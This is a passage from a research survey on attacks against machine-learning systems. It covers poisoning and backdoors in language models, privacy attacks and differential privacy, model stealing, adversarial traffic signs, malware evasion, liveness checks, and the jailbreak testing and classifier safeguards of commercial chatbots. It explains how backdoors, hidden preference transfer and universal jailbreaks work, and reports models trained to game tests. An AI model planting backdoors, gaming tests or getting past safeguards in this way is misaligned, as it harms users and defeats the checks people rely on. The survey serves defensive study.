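Suppose training settles on a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, because the task is the more prominent feature. An ordinary question from Michael doesn't involve number lists, so only b contributes, and it is just 0.1. The clean lists include the task without the German, so they push a towards 0. To keep fitting the poisoned examples, b then has to rise towards 1, and Michael's name alone is enough to bring out the German.

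The same effect appeared, though more weakly, with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model gaming the test it is given, under a prompt asking for that behaviour. Training on these alone left the rate of misaligned replies under that prompt at 6.7%, about the same as before training. When the examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned examples closely; unrelated instruction data didn't produce the effect. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

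### Filtering the data

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of filter on a conventional backdoor dataset, and both caught every poisoned example. They then built a subtler attack, in which a model told to love the United Kingdom wrote short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the country, but other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the UK. The attack also worked for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin.

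None of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped the attack. In one test, a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and who its target was still flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. When a tenth of the examples in the Reagan data had been removed at random, GPT-4.1 trained on the rest named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites. The rate was 64% after the informed model had filtered the data and 60% after another model had paraphrased every answer. Paraphrasing had a larger effect on the Stalin version, where the rate fell from 33% to 8%.

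These datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, far more than most attackers could arrange. Unlike in Souly's experiments, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000. How well clean data protects a model evidently depends on the behaviour the attacker wants to teach it.

Asking the trained models direct questions raised suspicion in every test of the plain pro-Reagan attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questions were much worse at detecting the attack when the researchers made the preference depend on a trigger.

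### Scanning and repairing finished models

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it needs a way to check the model itself for signs of poisoning. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, paid teams to build detectors and tested them on models the teams had never seen. Some detectors look for statistical oddities in the weights. Others try to reconstruct the trigger, which takes more computation but remained more effective as models grew.

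*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes four detectors that perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones when each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. The sample is small, and weaker backdoors barely lowered the scores in an earlier round on question answering. But an attacker whose trigger will reach thousands of users doesn't need it to work every time. Clean models also caused false alarms, because they sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that behave like triggers.

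A newer scanner from Microsoft tries to make a model repeat the poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring strings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The backdoors in those models all produced a fixed output, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives weaker evidence that could still show an investigator where to look. On one backdoored model, its top suggestions closely resembled the trigger, although none of them set off the backdoor.

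Once a backdoor is found, it still has to be removed, and ordinary safety training doesn't do this reliably. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues presented "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors survived this training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which one round of renewed safety training nearly eliminated backdoors with short triggers, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds. More specialised methods can do better, but in *AutoBackdoor* (2025), where an AI agent wrote natural-sounding triggers, no removal method fully suppressed the attack.

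Some repairs only hide the backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained image classifiers that leading methods had apparently cleaned, using 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. For two of the best methods, the backdoor's success rate recovered by about 82% and 85% on average. The same retraining didn't create a backdoor in models that had never had one. The repair that held best used the real trigger with correct labels, but defenders seldom have the trigger. Min and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need it and resisted retraining better than the others.

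Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch fails if any unidentified poison remains in the data, because the new model learns the backdoor again. "Unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of chosen examples without full retraining. In *MUBox* (2025), the success of these methods varied greatly with the attack and the setting, including when the defender had identified all the poison. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

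### Membership inference and data extraction

Privacy attacks depend on a model treating its training examples differently from other text. The simplest membership inference test measures how well the model predicts a record, such as a patient's notes. If the model predicts that record much better than similar ones it wasn't trained on, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on people with a certain illness, correctly guessing that a patient's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

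Data extraction recovers the training text itself. Researchers usually test for it by giving a language model the first 50 tokens of a training document and checking whether the next 50 it generates match the original. An output filter can block exact matches, but a model may still reproduce the same information in slightly different words. A more dependable defence limits how much the model learns from any one record.

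### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns this idea into a mathematical condition. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training procedure M satisfies the condition if, for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the perturbation budget written with the same letter. A smaller ε means more privacy. δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main bound fails.

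With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a particular person's record was in the data by at most e^ε, or about 2.7. An attacker who starts at 50% certainty can reach at most 2.7/3.7, or about 73%. If they start at 1%, they can reach only about 2.7%. The bound holds for every attack, even if the attacker has the weights and unlimited computing power.

To get this guarantee, developers change the training step. Normally, the software calculates a gradient for each example, averages the gradients over a batch and adjusts the weights accordingly. The private version first shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, then adds random noise to the total before averaging:

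update = (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

B is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient from example i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, so even a very unusual record can change the total by at most 1.

VaultGemma, an open model from Google with one billion parameters, shows how this works at scale (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Its training used batches of about 518,000 text sequences and noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times C in every direction. One sequence can shift the total by at most C, so the noise largely hides its effect, but a pattern found in every sequence can shift the total by up to 518,000 times C, which the noise barely affects. The software also picks the sequences for each batch at random, which makes any one of them even harder to detect. Over 100,000 updates, the total privacy loss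 was ε ≤ 2, with δ around one in ten billion.

The researchers tested about a million training samples and found no memorised text. Every earlier Gemma model without this protection had memorised a detectable amount. The protection lowers benchmark scores. The table compares the model's scores with those of Gemma 3, which is the same size but lacks the protection, and GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019.

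| Model | ARC-Easy (science questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | TriviaQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.78 | 39.09 | 11.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B, not private | 71.34 | 61.04 | 39.75 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, not private | 51.10 | 47.91 | 6.00 |

Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer design. But a large drop on TriviaQA is also expected from differentially private training, because a fact that appears in only a few documents is hard to distinguish from private data. The loss also affects the text VaultGemma generates. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy on AI topics of 43.2% for VaultGemma's text, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2.

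The guarantee is also weaker for a person than for a single sequence. It covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, where ε = 2 allows the odds to rise by a factor of 7.4. If a person's details appear in five sequences, the ε values add up to 10 and the factor is about 22,000, which is almost no protection. Real attacks usually succeed much less than the bound allows, though. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) audited a smaller private step, choosing how to mix public datasets, and measured no leak above 0.131 against a claimed ε of 1.

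Developers can preserve more accuracy by using the method only for fine-tuning, as *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does for a programming assistant that learns from a company's own code. This leaves the original training data unprotected, and Sinha and colleagues warn that it can create a false sense of security. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also objects that noisy training protects against an attacker who holds the weights, while users of a commercial service see only its outputs. Such a service may be giving up accuracy for more protection than it needs.

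### Copying a model through its answers

The most precise theft from a commercial language model so far used a simple fact about its last layer. Inside the model, a list of numbers g represents the text so far. The last layer multiplies g by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

z = W × g

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but g is much shorter. If g had two numbers and the vocabulary three tokens, all possible score lists would lie on one plane, and two lists pointing in different directions would determine it. For a real model, an attacker collects score lists until new ones are combinations of earlier ones. The attacker can then work out the length of g from the number of lists collected, and W from the lists themselves, up to a change of coordinates.

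In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They copied the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They also found the length of g for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that copying the layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. The services didn't return full score lists, but customers could see the probabilities of the top tokens and adjust the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could use both features to reconstruct the missing scores.

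The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Such changes help, because the best attack using both features needed only one query for every four scores, while the best version without probabilities needed 3.7 queries for each score, about 15 times as many. But some customers had good uses for the features, such as forcing a model to keep to a required format.

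Rate limits are harder to get right. An attacker can open many accounts, so the provider would have to keep a count of queries across all of them, and that record creates its own privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers can often get around systems meant to detect suspicious queries.

One layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other parts that people have copied, including prompts and the method a model uses to choose its next word. A competitor may not need any of these parts, because it can collect a large number of ordinary answers and train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Hiding probabilities does not prevent distillation, because it uses only the answers, which customers pay to receive.

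A watermark can't prevent distillation either, but it could help prove it afterwards. The provider puts a hidden statistical pattern or an odd response into its outputs, then checks whether a suspected copy reproduces it. The copier may try to remove the mark by paraphrasing the outputs. Draganov's results suggest this might not always work, since hidden preferences passed from one model to another even after paraphrasing. However, those results come from a study of an attack, not of watermarks. A provider would also need to show that a model not trained on its outputs wouldn't display the same trait by chance.

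### Why privacy has a guarantee and poisoning doesn't

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one record, and the developer can enforce that limit during training without knowing anything about the attacker. In principle, this also protects against poisoning, since a record that barely affects the model can't plant a backdoor. But Souly's attacker used 250 documents, which would fill at least 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. At ε = 2 per sequence, the combined ε is at least 820, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. Reducing it to 1 would require an ε about 800 times smaller for each sequence, and VaultGemma already loses a good deal of accuracy at ε = 2.

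Another defense with a proven guarantee splits the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Each poisoned document can then corrupt only one vote. But 250 poisoned documents could corrupt 250 votes, and training enough language models to outvote them would be prohibitively expensive.

Better mathematics may not be enough to prevent backdoors planted with 250 documents, because many true and useful facts that developers want models to learn also appear in only a few hundred documents. A rule that stopped any 250 documents from having much influence would remove those facts along with the backdoors. A defence against poisoning therefore has to tell good documents from bad ones, which requires a definition of harm, a problem that also affects research on jailbreaks.

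There is no comparable guarantee against model copying, because every useful answer reveals something about the model. But providers can respond quickly, because they can change what a service returns without retraining the model. A developer who discovers a backdoor may have to find all the poisoned documents and then pay for a new training run.

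## Tests of commercial vision and security products

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. Companies usually keep the models in their products secret and surround them with other software, so an attack that always works in the laboratory may fail against a commercial product. Researchers have tried such attacks on the sign readers in cars and on antivirus programs. Government agencies have tested liveness checks, which try to stop people from getting past face recognition with a photo or a mask.

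### Road signs

Many new cars use a camera to read road signs and show the speed limit on the dashboard. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind. The researchers had no access to the model inside the car, but their printed signs consistently misled it in real driving.

At the security conference NDSS in 2025, another team presented the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial cars. Some published attacks worked every time against one function of one system, but that success didn't carry over to others. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than people had expected from results on research models.

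A memory feature common in these cars may account for a good part of the difference. Once the system recognises a sign, it remembers the sign and its location, even if the camera then loses sight of it. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames as the car approaches a stop sign, and an attacker's stickers hide the sign from the detector in 90% of frames. One sighting is enough for the car to remember the sign, so the attack has to work in all 30 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of that would be

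0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

The car's memory makes it easier for an attacker to fake a sign and harder to hide a real one. If frames were independent, an object that the detector mistakes for a sign in only 10% of them would have a 96% chance of registering at least once in 30 frames. Successive frames look alike, so the real effect is probably smaller.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, an attack that uses an image generator to make posters that detectors mistake for road signs. Only 21% of people in a survey thought the pictures showed a real sign. Outdoors, a research detector called YOLO v5 recognised the posters as road signs in 83.3% of video frames. The researchers then drove two commercial cars past the posters ten times in each scenario, clearing the system's memory between runs. A false speed limit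 or "children crossing" sign appeared on the car's display 97% of the time.

The laboratory figure for YOLO v5 counts frames and the figure for the cars counts drives, so the two figures aren't evidence that the cars are easier to fool. The test of the cars was also small, took place on a sunny afternoon, and checked only what the car displayed. The researchers used a simulator to test the effect on driving, and a fake stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs.

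DiffSign may have worked on the cars because it doesn't depend much on one particular detector. An older attack, SIB, fooled the detector it was built for in 98.6% of simulated scenes but seven others in only 0.5% to 20.4%. DiffSign fooled the same eight detectors in 42% to 100% of scenes. When an older attack fails on a car, the most likely reason is that the car's detector differs from the one the attack was built for, whether or not the manufacturer has hardened it.

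Adding a defence to a sign detector can stop it from recognising genuine signs. The DiffSign paper tested three programs that look for suspicious regions in a picture. With the one that stopped the most attacks, 44% of attacks still succeeded and the detector recognised only 4% of genuine signs. With another, the detector still recognised 97% of genuine signs, but 83% of attacks succeeded.

### Why malware is different from an image

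An attacker can slightly change any pixel of a picture and still have a valid picture, but one wrong byte in a program's instructions can make it crash. An attacker modifying a program therefore can't simply follow the gradient, which may lead to a combination of features that no working file could have. For example, an attacker can add unused permissions to an Android app but can't remove the ones it needs.

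An altered malware file doesn't have to look like the original, so many attacks on malware detectors add harmless material that the malware ignores, much as spammers added innocent words to their emails. In *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), one method added an average of 1.9 megabytes to each file.

Researchers don't always check that altered malware still works, and counting a broken file as a successful evasion overstates the threat. *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020) did check, and found that 90% of the original malicious apps worked but that some of its evasion methods left many apps broken.

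### Antivirus products

Many of these tests use VirusTotal, a website that runs an uploaded file through about 70 antivirus engines. The tester sees each engine's verdict but not its internals. These engines don't always behave like the products people install, which may also monitor what a program does when it runs.

*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) tested 200 malware samples on VirusTotal before and after altering them to fool a research classifier. The average number of engines that detected a sample fell from about 47 to 35, according to figures in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026). The 2020 study's researchers had expected most commercial products to be unaffected. Most of the engines that had caught the originals still caught the altered files, but the changes had not been tuned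 to evade them.

Košťál and Jureček also collected the success rates that other researchers reported for their tools. The table compares these rates on research classifiers, mainly EMBER, with those on commercial products. The commercial figures for Gym-malware come from the 2023 comparison, which tested nine leading products.

| Attack tool | Research classifiers | Commercial products |
|---|---|---|
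| AMG | 53.84% on EMBER, 11.41% on MalConv | 2.31% on average |
| GAMMA (section injection) | 74.26% on EMBER | 17.33% and 14.93% on two products |
| MAB-Malware | 74% to 97% | 32% to 48% |
| MalwareTotal | 98.67% on EMBER | 92.63% and 98.52% on the same two products |
| Gym-malware | 10% to 24% | 19.02% to 67.23%, average 44.11% |

Commercial products usually resisted attacks better than the research classifiers did. Gym-malware was an exception and evaded the products more often, although its two evasion rates come from different teams and different malware. MalwareTotal almost always evaded the two products that had stopped most of GAMMA's files, so the low evasion rates for AMG and GAMMA may not mean that any product is well protected.

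*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested 1,000 malware samples against McAfee, Comodo, Kaspersky, ClamAV and a Microsoft product. Its attack succeeded more than 30% of the time against four of the five. The files that evaded detection needed changes to fewer than six blocks of code. For three of the products, more than 90% of these files needed a change to only one block.

Laboratory figures can also exaggerate how easily a detector is evaded. Košťál and Jureček report that 98.35% of the altered files in one of their collections evaded EMBER. But EMBER had recognised only 42.1% of the malware in the original collection, so more than half of it would have evaded EMBER unaltered. They also ran several tools on each file, kept the best result and left out files for which every tool had failed. This is a sensible way to build a training set, but it makes 98.35% a poor estimate of how often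 altering a new piece of malware would let it evade EMBER.

### Evasion competitions

Public competitions better show what happens when people adapt their attacks to a detector. In the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, entrants attacked six malware detectors that other entrants had built. Each detector had to flag fewer than 1% of harmless files. Across almost 90,000 submissions, attacks evaded the best detectors less than 0.2% of the time, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021).

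The leading attackers did much better than that rate suggests, each getting between 25 and 32 pieces of malware past all six detectors. The winner needed 600 queries for 196 evasions, or about three queries each. Most submissions failed, but a few skilled people succeeded regularly. The leading attackers were also the leading defenders and had used what they knew about their own detectors. Even so, it was the first year in which nobody got a perfect score against the malware detectors. Four entrants got a perfect score against CUJO AI's detectors for phishing pages, where most entrants needed only five to eight queries for each success.

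*Against All Odds* (2020) describes the winning defence in an earlier contest, run by Microsoft. The defence combined different kinds of classifier with a "stateful" method, which takes earlier queries into account. This can expose someone who submits many versions of the same file, even if each version would look harmless on its own.

A 2025 competition on Android malware set stricter conditions. Detectors trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 had to classify newer ones from 2020 to 2022. In one track, the attacker knew the detector's features and output probabilities and could change up to 100 features per app. In another, the attacker knew neither the model nor its features and had to alter real apps without breaking them. A detector qualified for either track only if it flagged at most 1% of harmless apps.

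*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a winning entry. An app first goes to a network with strong adversarial training. If that network isn't confident that the app is malicious, a second network with weaker adversarial training and fewer false alarms examines it, with help from an anomaly detector. If they don't flag it either, the system keeps the first network's answer. The two networks learn to represent apps differently, so a change that fools one may make the app look anomalous to the other.

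### Whether adversarial training helps malware detectors

DeepTrust's developers found that adversarial training made their detectors more robust without hurting ordinary performance, which it usually does in image classifiers. *PAD* (2023) directly compares an adversarially trained Android detector with commercial products. Against three attacks on real apps, the detector did about as well as Microsoft's scanner and better than scanners from McAfee, Symantec and Comodo. The test was harder for the trained detector because the attackers knew which features it used but not which ones the scanners used. However, the detector had limited success against one of the three attacks, which imitates harmless apps.

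Adversarial training examples have to resemble what an attacker can really do. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), detectors trained on altered feature lists that didn't come from working apps stayed weak against altered apps. Training on altered apps helped more, but mainly against attacks on the same part of the app. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) bypassed the machine learning component of a commercial antivirus product. It also warns that adversarial training can reduce robustness to other attacks, and recommends training on the full range of changes possible in real files.

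Attackers can also exploit retraining. Košťál and Jureček raised the evasion rate against a detector from 26.1% to 92.8% by adding altered malware with the wrong labels to its training data, where the mislabeled samples made up just 0.5% of the total. An antivirus company that collects new samples from the public has to label them correctly before it can safely retrain a detector on them.

### Face recognition and liveness checks

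A bank that opens accounts online may ask a customer for a selfie and compare it with an identity document. Face matching alone can't distinguish a live person from a photograph of that person. Liveness checks, also called presentation attack detection, are designed to do this. An active check requires the user to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive check only analyses the image.

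The two error rates that matter for these products are the share of attacks they miss and the share of genuine users they reject. Neither rate means much without the other, because a check that rejected everybody would miss no attacks.

NIST tested passive checks in 2023, in Ngan, Grother and Hom's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. Developers submitted 82 algorithms, and the test used about 20,000 attack attempts in nine categories and 21,000 genuine presentations, according to a passage reproduced by GuruFocus. NIST kept some attack types secret so that developers couldn't prepare specifically for them. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that the best algorithms caught most attacks and that combining several improved the results. Realistic silicone masks were much harder to detect. Only three algorithms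 kept false rejections below 5% in that part of the test, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*, which calls higher rates unusable in production.

The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested products under conditions closer to real use. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally covered six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active systems met the department's limit on missed attacks, but only one passive system did. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users, and took an average of 23 seconds.

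Only one of the 18 systems caught every attack. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a company announcement, identifies it as Identy.io's active check. The system rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. A company might accept that rate for a large bank transfer but not for every login.

It is hard to tell whether liveness checks are improving. Paravision missed 3.3% of attacks in the department's previous test, according to the company's *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor*, so its miss rate has roughly halved. But a passive system from ID R&D caught every attack in that earlier test, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, and no passive system did so in 2025. Different attacks or different entrants could explain both changes. Measuring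 a trend would require running old and new products against the same attacks, including some that their developers had never seen.

An overall error rate can also hide a serious weakness. Aware, another company in the 2025 test, blocked every attack in one class with its passive check, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. But Paravision's passive system was the only one within the overall limit, so Aware's must have missed too many attacks of other kinds, and an attacker who knows this will choose one of those.

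Unlike the adaptive attacks used to audit image defences, the department's liveness tests of passive systems used samples recorded earlier, so nobody could adjust an attack after seeing a system's output. Tests with photos and masks also don't cover an attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video directly into the software. The results are therefore good evidence of how well the systems detect known kinds of spoof, but weak evidence of how they would handle an attacker who studies one product.

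### Hardening, secrecy and layers

A product can resist an attack because its developers hardened the model, because the attacker doesn't know the model, or because another check catches what the model misses. AMG's results on antivirus products point to the second explanation. Its trained attacker evaded the products 2.31% of the time, but random choices among the same changes succeeded 11.65% of the time. If the products were robust to these changes, the random choices should have failed too. The trained attacker had probably learned weaknesses specific to EMBER, and the products had different ones.

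How long secrecy protects a product depends on how easily an attacker can practise on it. Anyone can buy an antivirus program and test files on their own computer. Practising on a traffic-sign reader requires a car, which is expensive, but the manufacturer gets no warning. A bank can run its liveness check on its own servers, count failed attempts and lock the account, so an attacker gets far fewer chances than against a product with the same error rate that can be tested privately.

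Layered defences are harder to assess from outside. An antivirus product may block a file because few other customers have it, or stop it once it starts to encrypt documents, and a test of the file scanner alone doesn't measure either defence. The evasion rates above therefore probably overstate how often altered malware would do damage. The memory in sign readers also affects attacks, but it was presumably designed for ordinary driving, where a lorry can block the camera's view of a sign.

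Liveness checks are the clearest case of deliberate hardening, since their purpose is to detect attacks. But they come largely from biometrics research on photos and masks, and the published results don't show whether adversarial training was used. The evidence for adversarial training in malware detection comes from research systems such as DeepTrust and PAD. Some vendors may use it too, but antivirus companies and car makers seldom disclose how they train their models, so a good test result can't be credited to adversarial machine learning research.

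Published results often leave out the names of the products. The DiffSign team hid the car brands while it disclosed the weakness to the manufacturers, and the MalwareTotal results list the two antivirus products only as "AMS A" and "AMS B". The Department of Homeland Security also withholds names, which Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes as a possible barrier to understanding the results. Companies that do well can identify themselves, as Paravision, Idemia and Identy.io did. A buyer can't learn from the department's results who made PAD-A 6, the active system that came last in every category.

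## Tests of language model services in use

Unlike most antivirus companies and car makers, the leading chatbot companies publish a good deal about their safeguards and let some outsiders attack them before release. Researchers can therefore investigate whether a service has become harder to attack and, if so, which methods were responsible. But outsiders need the companies' cooperation for the most thorough tests, and the companies run many of the other tests themselves.

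### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. At first it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute published its first public assessment, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025.

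AISI's testers pose as attackers and record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. They compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Experts took 10 minutes to break the first model and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

A jailbreak that was already public worked on the first model, while the second required a new one. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore reflect whether the developer had fixed a known vulnerability. The comparison also covers only two models, which AISI doesn't name. Seven hours is one working day for an expert, though AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It adds that its test measures whether a model complies, so the answers could still be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

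AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Protection also varied greatly between companies and topics. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some filters cover only one kind of misuse, and a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to block. Davies also found models with open weights 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the training to refuse, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

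AISI's testers often have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that they could test the others separately. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks. But thousands of outsiders can keep trying after launch, and one who succeeds can share the jailbreak.

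In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems, so the hours an expert needs to find one may become a less useful measure. AISI's testers also found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, some within hours. The security company Penligent reports this, citing OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones.

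Most of AISI's other red-team posts in 2026 are about how models behave on their own or how well companies monitor them. AISI also isn't guaranteed access to new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports from September that neither company would let AISI test its new models. Two months later, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AISI did appear in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, but in the part about the model's own behaviour, not the part about safeguards against misuse.

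### A price for breaking each model

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four companies' models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to break each one. Its software automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

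Breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every field tested and $24 for hacking alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

The GPT-5.6 test and AISI's measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. OpenAI had already fixed the jailbreaks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who does little beyond running the software. For some models, adding expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound on the cost of one search method, and a skilled person might find a cheaper one.

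The comparison between companies is more reliable because all four models faced the same attacks. An attacker can choose between services, so $14,000 worth of protection on one model does little to stop someone who can get the same help from another for $58. The protection still defends the company's own service, and it protects the public if the better-defended model can do things the others can't.

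### How a classifier safeguard works

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter users' messages and the model's replies, are probably the best documented safeguard in a commercial chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the first version.

The developers start with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what is and isn't allowed. It might allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes thousands of requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Without the allowed topics, a filter trained on these examples would learn to block anything that mentions chemistry.

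Next, software translates and rewords these examples and rewrites some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The developers add harmless requests written by contractors, then train two language models on the whole collection, one to classify requests and the other to classify replies.

This is a form of adversarial training applied to the filter instead of the chatbot, using attacks that another model writes in advance. If a new kind of attack appears, the developers can update the constitution or the examples and retrain the filter without changing the chatbot.

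The reply classifier has to work while the chatbot is still writing, because users see the text as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the limit is 0.5 and the estimates for the first four tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.72, the software stops the reply at the fourth token. Users can therefore see part of a reply that starts harmlessly before the software stops it.

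### Bounties for breaking the first version

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs such programmes, and that 183 took part. It estimates that together they spent about 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

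One reported attack appeared to succeed because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it alone would have missed the error.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built an improved version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% succeeded against the chatbot alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

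The 4.4% comes from a fixed set of prompts, so it might not hold against people who adapt. In February 2025 Anthropic therefore invited the public to try to get a demonstration system to answer eight forbidden questions, all about chemical weapons. In one week 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

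The demonstration was easier to break than a real service because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions in the answer to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't use the monitoring that might have led it to investigate people who repeatedly triggered them.

### A cheaper successor

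The first version judged requests and replies separately, so it could miss an exchange that looked harmful only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement.

The researchers also measured how jailbreaks of this kind affect the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of very hard science questions, but it scored 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get a much less useful assistant, though the gap between the two scores suggests that some jailbreaks could reduce the model's abilities less than either of these.

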